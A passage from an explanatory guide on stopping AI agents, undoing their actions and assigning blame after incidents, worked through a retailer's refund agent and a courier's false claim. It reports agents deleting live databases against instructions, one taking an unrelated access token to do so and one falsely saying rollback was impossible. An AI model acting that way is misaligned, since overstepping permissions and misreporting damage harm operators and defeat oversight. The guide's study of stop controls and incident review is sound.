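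In their tests, a scheduled action still went ahead after a confirmed cancellation, and also when the system only stopped issuing new permissions. The action failed only when the service carrying it out also refused anything based on the old permission. The tests ran on one machine without real outside services, but the retailer can still use their three possible results for a stop: stopped, not stopped and can't tell. If the courier doesn't answer, the result is "can't tell".

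A stop order can also affect too many agents. If the photograph sub-agent also works for the drafting assistant, shutting down every agent below the refund agent would interrupt the drafting assistant's work too. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking only agents that have no other valid source of authority. The photograph sub-agent could then continue the drafting assistant's work but would have to drop the refund agent's tasks.

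The refund agent can send the courier's agent a cancellation request through the A2A protocol. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for this request, says only that if the courier's agent supports cancellation, the sender should expect no more updates. The work itself may continue. If the task has already finished, the request produces an error, according to Ghumare.

The contract should therefore require the courier to have someone on call at all hours who can stop its agent and confirm within 15 minutes which tasks have stopped. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch", under which an agreed event ends an agent's authority and determines the legal status of anything it does afterwards. This could help the retailer in a dispute with the courier, but it might not bind a customer who never saw the contract.

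### Payments after a stop order

The retailer can estimate its exposure as follows:

payments after the order = payments per hour × hours the token stays valid + queued payments

At 1,200 refunds a day, the agent makes 50 an hour. A one-hour token received just before the order to stop therefore allows up to 50 more refunds, worth 10,000 euros at the 200-euro limit. The ten queued refunds could add another 2,000 euros if the queue doesn't check the token again.

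A faulty agent may work much faster than usual. The courier's five payments were three seconds apart, and the last column shows what would happen if the agent kept up that pace.

| Token valid for | At the normal rate | At one payment every three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 payments, 800 euros | 100 payments, 20,000 euros |
| 1 hour | 50 payments, 10,000 euros | 1,200 payments, 240,000 euros |
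| 8 hours | 400 payments, 80,000 euros | 9,600 payments, 1.92 million euros |

An agent with five-minute tokens has to renew them 288 times a day, and its refunds stop within five minutes if the service that issues the tokens fails. That seems acceptable, since a short delay to a refund does little harm. The payment service could also cap the agent at 100 refunds an hour, which would cut the worst case for a one-hour token from 240,000 euros to 20,000. If the payment service can check a list of stopped agents before each payment, the token's lifetime hardly matters.

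### Three deleted databases

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three incidents in which agents deleted live databases despite their instructions. In all three, nobody stopped the deletion in time, and the data survived only because the agent couldn't reach every copy.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got the data back, although Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development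 and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode.

In February 2026, a coding agent was moving DataTalks.Club's infrastructure when it ran a command that deletes everything listed in a particular file. The file was out of date, and someone who saw only the command couldn't have known that it would delete the live database. The command also deleted the automated snapshots, but Amazon's support staff found another snapshot and restored the data a day later.

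In April 2026, an agent working on a test system for PocketOS, a rental software company, ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions banned destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

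TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the cloud provider, Railway, didn't ask for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the database. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and changed its system to delay deletions.

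Recovery isn't always possible. In October 2026, Landymore reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show. TechRadar reported in *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* that hundreds of days of production work were lost.

The retailer should keep backups under credentials that none of its agents have, and delay permanent deletion. It also shouldn't rely on an agent to explain the damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that in 68% of the reports that described how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

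### Actions that can be reversed or only compensated

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if another action exactly cancels it, compensable if nothing can exactly cancel it but a further action can produce an acceptable result, and irreversible if compensation is impossible or too expensive.

| Action | Remedy | What the log must contain |
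|---|---|---|
| Change a delivery address | Reversible before dispatch: restore the old address | Old and new address, and any later change |
| Merge a software change | The code is reversible; its effects on customers may not be | Versions before and after, and when the change was live |
| Pay a false claim | Compensable: recover the money | Payment reference, amount, recipient and claim number |
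| Email private data to a stranger | Irreversible: warn the customer and limit further harm | Recipient, time and exactly what the agent sent |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent restoring it already has the power to do so, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A good audit log may meet only the first. The 900-euro payment fails the second because only the courier can return the money.

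Reid and colleagues recommend a clearance period for transactions between organisations. If the payment service held every courier payment for 24 hours, the retailer could cancel a false claim before the money left.

Restoring an old copy can also destroy later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file erased changes someone else had made after the agent's edit. Merging the versions kept later changes if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, but a person had to resolve overlapping changes. Before restoring anything, the retailer's software should therefore compare the current version with the one the agent left.

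It is hard to judge how easily a tool's actions can be undone. A reviewer with AI assistance agreed with Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings for only 75 of 148 tools, and rated 67 of the other 73 harder to undo than the draft did. The reviewer was one of the paper's two authors and mostly approved AI suggestions, so the disagreement is weak evidence about which ratings are right. Still, it suggests that the retailer should test a recovery method before relying on it.

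Each action's entry should also link to the evidence behind it, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends. If the photograph sub-agent misread a batch of images, staff could find every refund based on those images.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) found 128 public reports of people using recovery features in agent software, and only 19 described a full recovery. Of the 15 reports on rollback, one described full success. People are probably more likely to report failures, so these figures aren't success rates. But none of the 26 coding harnesses offered compensation for effects outside the agent's own system, so the retailer will have to write its own procedure for recovering money.

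### When stopping does harm

A sudden stop can leave work half done. The agent may have paid a customer without recording the payment, or changed only half the records it was meant to change in a database. Restarting is risky too, because resuming after an approval pause repeated a completed action in both versions of LangGraph that Khan tested. The payment tool should therefore give each intended refund a unique number and issue only one refund per number.

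An eight-hour shutdown would also delay 400 customer refunds, which would take staff about 13 hours to handle at two minutes each.

The benefits of a short pause usually outweigh its cost. Suppose each delayed refund costs 1 euro in complaints, and a real fault would cost 2,000 euros an hour. A one-hour pause that delays 50 refunds costs 50 euros, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 2.5%. Blocking only the refund tool is often best, because the agent can still answer customers while staff check the payments.

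### A stop drill

The retailer can find out how well its stop works by staging one with test payments:

1. Start 20 invented claims, with one payment under way, one waiting for approval, one in the queue and one with the sub-agent. Ask the courier to include a test task.
2. Send the manager on duty a realistic alert without warning them of the exact time.
3. After the stop order, watch the payment service's records until the longest token has expired. The harness's own report isn't enough.
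4. Try to recover the test payments and restore a backup.
5. Restart the agent and check for duplicate payments.

An invented first result might look like this:

| Figure to record | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alert to stop order | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time from order to last payment | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Payments after the order | 14 | 0 or 1 |
| Sub-agents and queued jobs still active after a minute | 3 | 0 |
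| Tasks whose status nobody could establish | 1, at the courier | 0 |
| Test payments recovered | 11 of 14 | All |
| Duplicate payments after the restart | 2 | 0 |

At 50 refunds an hour, about three payments would go through during the manager's four-minute delay, compared with 14 after the order. The retailer should therefore fix the token and the queue before training managers to react faster. It should repeat the drill after any major change to the harness or the payment system, and at least once at night, when the manager on duty may never have stopped an agent before.

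## Investigating an incident and assigning responsibility

Once staff have stopped an agent, the evidence starts to disappear. The retailer deletes transcripts after four months, the model provider may delete its copies sooner, and a restart can wipe whatever the agent held in memory. The investigators should therefore secure the evidence first and discuss blame last:

1. Preserve the logs. Suspend deletion for claim C-7731 and copy every entry about it, along with the prompts, rules and model version in use that day. Record a hash of each copy, and ask the courier in writing to keep its own records.
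2. Fix the timeline. Correct for slow clocks, and use parent IDs to order steps that happened close together.
3. Rebuild the delegation chain, from the person who granted the authority down to the service that moved the money.
4. Compare each step with the rules in force at that moment.
5. Test what would have happened if one thing had been different.
6. State what nobody can establish, and which record would have settled it.

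The head of customer service gave the refund agent its permission, so someone else should lead the investigation.

### The rules on the day

The linked records already give the retailer a timeline and most of the delegation chain for the 900-euro claim. The fourth step is easy to get wrong because the rules have since changed. On 14 October the limit applied to each refund, and every payment was within it. The limit on each claim's total came later, and an investigator who applied it would wrongly conclude that the refund agent broke the rules with its second payment.

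If decision 88, the agent's standing permission, covers only refunds to customers, all five payments were still unauthorized, and the harness did not catch this because it checked the amount but not the recipient. The retailer would need a different fix for this fault than for the splitting of the payment.

### Several causes of one loss

In the fifth step, the investigators change one thing at a time and calculate the resulting loss. The table uses the earlier break-even calculation's assumption that a manager catches 75% of wrong payments.

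| If only this had been different | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The claims agent sent no false claim | 0 euros |
| The refund agent requested all 900 euros at once, so a manager had to decide | 225 euros |
| The harness sent payments to non-customers to a manager | 225 euros |
| The limit covered the claim's total, so a manager decided on everything after the first payment | 360 euros |
| A monitor paused the agent within three seconds of the total passing 200 euros | 360 euros |

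All five are causes because changing any one of them would have reduced the expected loss. The savings add up to 3,330 euros on a loss of 900, so they can't serve as percentages of blame. They are more useful for choosing what to fix. The retailer can't make the courier's agent honest, but it can change the other four causes.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) observes that failures in complex tasks often come from several compounding errors, so methods that correct a single step can't capture them. The courier's claim is an example of this kind of failure.

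### Running the agent again

Simple arithmetic is enough to work out the effect of changing a fixed rule, but it can't establish why the refund agent split the payment. Suppose the agent starts each run with a list of past claims, one of which staff had paid in instalments. An investigator who reads the transcript might blame the list, but the agent might have split the payment without it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript, however carefully, can't separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. They recommend restoring the agent to a point before the failure, changing only the suspected part of its history, and letting it continue.

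The retailer could do this 50 times with the list and 50 times without it, using a test payment service. If the agent split the payment in 40 runs with the list and 10 without, the list raised the rate from 20% to 80%. Assuming the list never discourages splitting, it caused about three-quarters of the splits in the runs that included it. That is good evidence that the list encourages splitting, but there is still about a one-in-four chance that the agent would have split this particular payment without it.

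The restored agent also has to behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed sequence of actions and no language model, in an environment where tool calls sometimes failed at random. The restored copy diverged from the live run in 9 of 24 cases when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20% failed. The saved copies looked identical but lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference.

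The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the fault. The final scores matched too. The retailer should therefore compare an unchanged rerun with the original log, step by step, before it changes anything. A careless rerun would leave out events like the timed-out payment at 10:02:17. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, the retailer may not be able to run the test.

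### How well software finds the agent at fault

Researchers call this task failure attribution. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether software can identify the agent responsible and the decisive step in 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Du and Chen report that the best of the original methods, which had a language model judge the log, identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

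In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest action that, if corrected, would have made a failed run succeed. To find it, their software corrects each step in turn, reruns the rest and stops at the first correction that works. It also creates examples by planting errors in successful runs. They trained a small model on more than 2,000 examples from both methods, then tested it on Who&When.

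Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 new failures along with everything each agent had received, which Who&When leaves out. These are the results when the software didn't know the correct answer to the agents' task:

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, teams designed by hand | 64% | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, teams assembled automatically | 64% | 37% |
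| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 59% | 26% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records and reruns | 61% | 28% |

Knowing the correct answer raised Chen and colleagues' results on complete records to 66% and 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those results fell to 54% and 17%. The retailer should therefore keep each agent's inputs as well as its outputs.

Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying its mistake. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), one model named the right agent in 60% of the hand-designed runs but the right step in only 7%. An investigation that relied on such results would often blame the right agent for the wrong step.

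Newer methods are better at finding the step where a run went wrong. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received. In one example, a program correctly names two towns, but the next agent misreads one of them. An investigator who only traced where the final answer came from might blame the program. Across 1,228 failed runs, the method found the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a single reading of the whole log. On three of the sets of runs, checking only the most relevant hand-overs worked at least as well as checking all of them.

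Some of those runs came from *Who&When Pro*, which replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and then inserted one error, producing 12,326 failures. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because software now diagnoses nearly all of them correctly. Failures with one planted error are probably easier to diagnose than the courier's claim, though, because each has a single cause.

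### Why the scores are hard to trust

A failure attribution method can score well without reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always naming the last step as the decisive one was right 67% to 96% of the time on its data. Most of those failures were omissions, where the agent gave up, and the labelling rule put the decisive step at that point. Reruns could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and in about 2% of failures in simulated retail customer service.

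Experts disagree as well. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts each marked the faulty steps in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16% were marked by all three experts and 56% by only one. The experts often had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. When models from different companies each read a log once, their combined ranking matched the experts better than three readings by one model did.

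The definitions can also assign responsibility to different components. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have changed the result. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker instead if it was supposed to catch that error and didn't. In the courier's case, the claims agent would be responsible under the first definition, but under the second it might be whichever component should have checked the recipient. Assigning responsibility is partly a decision about whose job it was to catch the error, and a more capable model can't settle that from the log alone.

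The retailer can still use these tools to decide where to start reading. It could ask models from two or three companies for suspect steps and have a person check the steps that the most models name. The specialists needed about 31 minutes for each of the longer runs, which averaged 33 steps, so this could save considerable time in a large incident. The courier's claim is short enough to read in full.

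### Audita's graded verdicts

*Audita*, which Du and Chen published in August 2026, is an attempt to divide responsibility when several companies' machines contribute to an accident. Besides citing earlier messages, each signed message states its intended effect, such as "the courier receives 180 euros". When someone reports a harmful outcome, the software works backwards through the citations:

1. It discards commands whose intended effect never happened. The refund attempt that timed out would drop out here.
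2. It looks for the smallest set of messages that someone would have to change to prevent the outcome.
3. It reruns the incident with those changes to confirm that they prevent it.
4. It compares each party's conduct with duties that the parties registered in advance.

The degree of responsibility is 1 / (number of messages to change + number of other messages the test has to hold fixed). If changing one agent's message would have prevented the harm, that agent gets 1. If two agents each gave an order that was enough to cause the harm, both orders would have to change to prevent it, so each agent gets 1/2.

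These degrees needn't add up to 1, so in the courier's case the claims agent and the refund agent could both get 1. Du and Chen designed the measure so that dividing an action among more messages doesn't lower the degree. The refund agent therefore couldn't lower its degree by paying in five parts. The method also covers omissions, such as a supervisor's failure to send a required stop order.

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of agents solving school mathematics problems. They measured how far the reported degrees of responsibility were from the true ones.

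| Method | Error (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Correct one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Average each agent's contribution across many combinations | 0.223 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

In 95% to 98% of the harmful incidents, an agent that should have caught the error shared responsibility with the one that made it, so a method that names a single culprit would miss one of them. Language models also named a culprit in every accident that had no culprit, even when the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer, while Audita named none in 300 such cases.

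Audita scored perfectly on a second set of tests, based on real robot accidents, but the score means less because the researchers calculated the correct answers using the same theory of causation that Audita uses. The tests of deliberate framing are more informative. In 600 incidents, an attacker with a valid key made an innocent agent a real cause of the harm. Audita identified the agent as a cause every time but never as culpable, because the agent had broken no duty.

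The guarantees depend on three assumptions: investigators can rerun the system exactly, agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. The retailer rents its model from a vendor that may not run it identically twice, so the retailer would get statistical evidence at best. The courier would also have to join the scheme. On Who&When's logs, which come from systems that nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 41% of the time, no better than ordinary language models.

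### When the logs are missing

Text written by agents sometimes remains after the logs are gone. Nian and colleagues tested a method that slightly biases each agent's word choice according to a secret key. The bias is meant to be statistical, so an auditor needs the key to detect it. In their experiments with four to six agents working together, the auditor could attribute 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent.

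With every agent identifier removed, the method identified the right agent 22% to 24% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. That might give an investigator a lead, but it is far too unreliable for assigning blame.

The method has to be in place before the agents write anything. It can recover which agent wrote each passage in a final document and the order of the passages, but not which agents exchanged messages. It also can't establish whether anyone followed the rules. In the retailer's case, it might help show which agent wrote a disputed email. It wouldn't help with a payment because a payment contains too little text, so the payment service's records matter more there.

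### Causing harm, breaking a duty and owing money

Investigators often ask "who was responsible?" as if it had one answer. It helps to ask separately who caused the loss, who broke a duty and who has to pay, because the answers can all differ:

- The photograph sub-agent may have contributed to the loss by accurately describing a misleading picture. It would then be a cause without having broken any duty.
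- Suppose a reviewer skipped that day's random checks. The reviewer broke a duty, but the money had already left, so the checks couldn't have prevented the loss.
- The courier usually has to return money it had no right to receive, even if a faulty parcel record misled it and nobody there did anything wrong.

An AI agent can cause an incident, but it has no money and no legal duties of its own. If an investigation finds that an agent caused the incident, the next step is to find out which person or company should have prevented it.

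### Assigning duties in advance

When Du and Chen changed only the registered duties, not the facts, the finding of who was culpable changed in 70% of cases. The retailer should therefore agree on duties before an incident, while nobody yet knows who will benefit from the wording.

| Party | Duty | Evidence that it was met | In the 900-euro claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Announce model changes and keep copies of calls for an agreed time | Notices and stored calls | No known breach |
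| Agent vendor | Make limits enforceable in software and log refusals and retries | Test results before each release | Depends on whether the contract required a check on recipients |
| Deployer (the retailer) | Set safe limits, provide enough reviewers and keep the logs | Inventory, staffing and test results | Monitored each payment separately |
| Agent owner (head of customer service) | Keep permissions accurate and act on warnings | Dated decisions with reasons | Didn't make sure the software enforced decision 88 |
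| Approver | Check the evidence and refuse if it is too weak | What the approver saw, and for how long | Never received a request |
| Outside partner (the courier) | Send only claims that a named employee has confirmed, and preserve its logs | Signed messages and confirmations | Sent a false claim |

Each duty needs one named holder. If the vendor and the retailer both have to check recipients, each may assume the other does it. The courier's duty in the table also has to be in the contract, because an internal policy doesn't bind another company.

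For the 900-euro claim, the retailer can reasonably ask the courier for its money back and correct its own permissions and software. It still doesn't know why the claims agent made the claim or whether the photograph showed the right parcel. The courier's log could show why the claim was made, and perhaps whether the parcel was the right one. The retailer also doesn't know why the refund agent split the payment, which the reruns could help explain.

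### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but Elish argued that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense.

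In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. US crash investigators blamed the driver's distraction but also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

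Faulty records can make it much harder to assign responsibility correctly. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using evidence from its Horizon accounting software. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The managers had struggled to defend themselves partly because they couldn't see the data they needed.

There are two replies to Elish, and both have some force. The first is that operators are sometimes careless, and if approvers never faced consequences, some would stop reading what they approve. Vasquez, for example, had the job of watching the road. But fear of blame doesn't give an approver more time or better information. The second is that employers generally have to pay for harm their staff cause at work, so an approver is unlikely to owe the 900 euros personally. But losing a job or a reputation can hurt more than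 paying a bill.

A fair test is whether a competent colleague with the same screen and workload would probably have made the same decision. Most people in Anthropic's test approved the planted dangerous command. If most of the retailer's managers approve a similar planted claim, disciplining the manager who approved a real one would achieve little, and the retailer should change the request or the workload instead. If nearly all of them refuse it, the case for holding that manager responsible is much stronger.

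In the courier's case there was no approver, so the blame might well fall on the head of customer service. That would be fair only if this person was able to get the software changed and had some warning that couriers were using it.

### Product liability and the logs

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless.

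The directive wouldn't help the retailer recover its 900 euros, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim only for death, injury, damaged property, or lost or corrupted data that they don't use for work. For example, a customer could have a claim if a defective agent deleted family photographs.

Its evidence rules matter to anyone who supplies agents. If a claimant presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

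The directive partly discourages companies from avoiding disclosure by keeping no logs. A product is also presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question, and the directive's introduction gives missing legally required logging as an example. That presumption may not apply to an agent that the AI Act doesn't require to keep logs, but without logs its maker would have little evidence to defend itself.

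Claimants generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and usually up to ten years after the product went on sale. The retailer's 30-month retention period could therefore be too short for an agent it supplies to customers.

The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims based on carelessness still depend mainly on national law.

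### What courts have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot on the airline's website that told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The customer kept a screenshot of the conversation. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website. The tribunal awarded the customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

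The vendor can also face claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers using its software. In 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of a wider group. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

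*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal, is the closest case to the retailer's problem because programs made the deals. A fault on a trading platform led to sales at about 250 times the market price. The platform reversed the sales, but the court held that it had no right to. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the seller's programmer knew when writing the program and up to the time of the trades.

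That reasoning may not fully apply to a language model, whose developer doesn't write a rule for each decision. But a court would probably still want to know what the people who set up the refund agent expected it to do. The retailer's best evidence would be decision 88, its instructions to the agent and any earlier warnings about couriers, all with dates that nobody could have changed after the loss.
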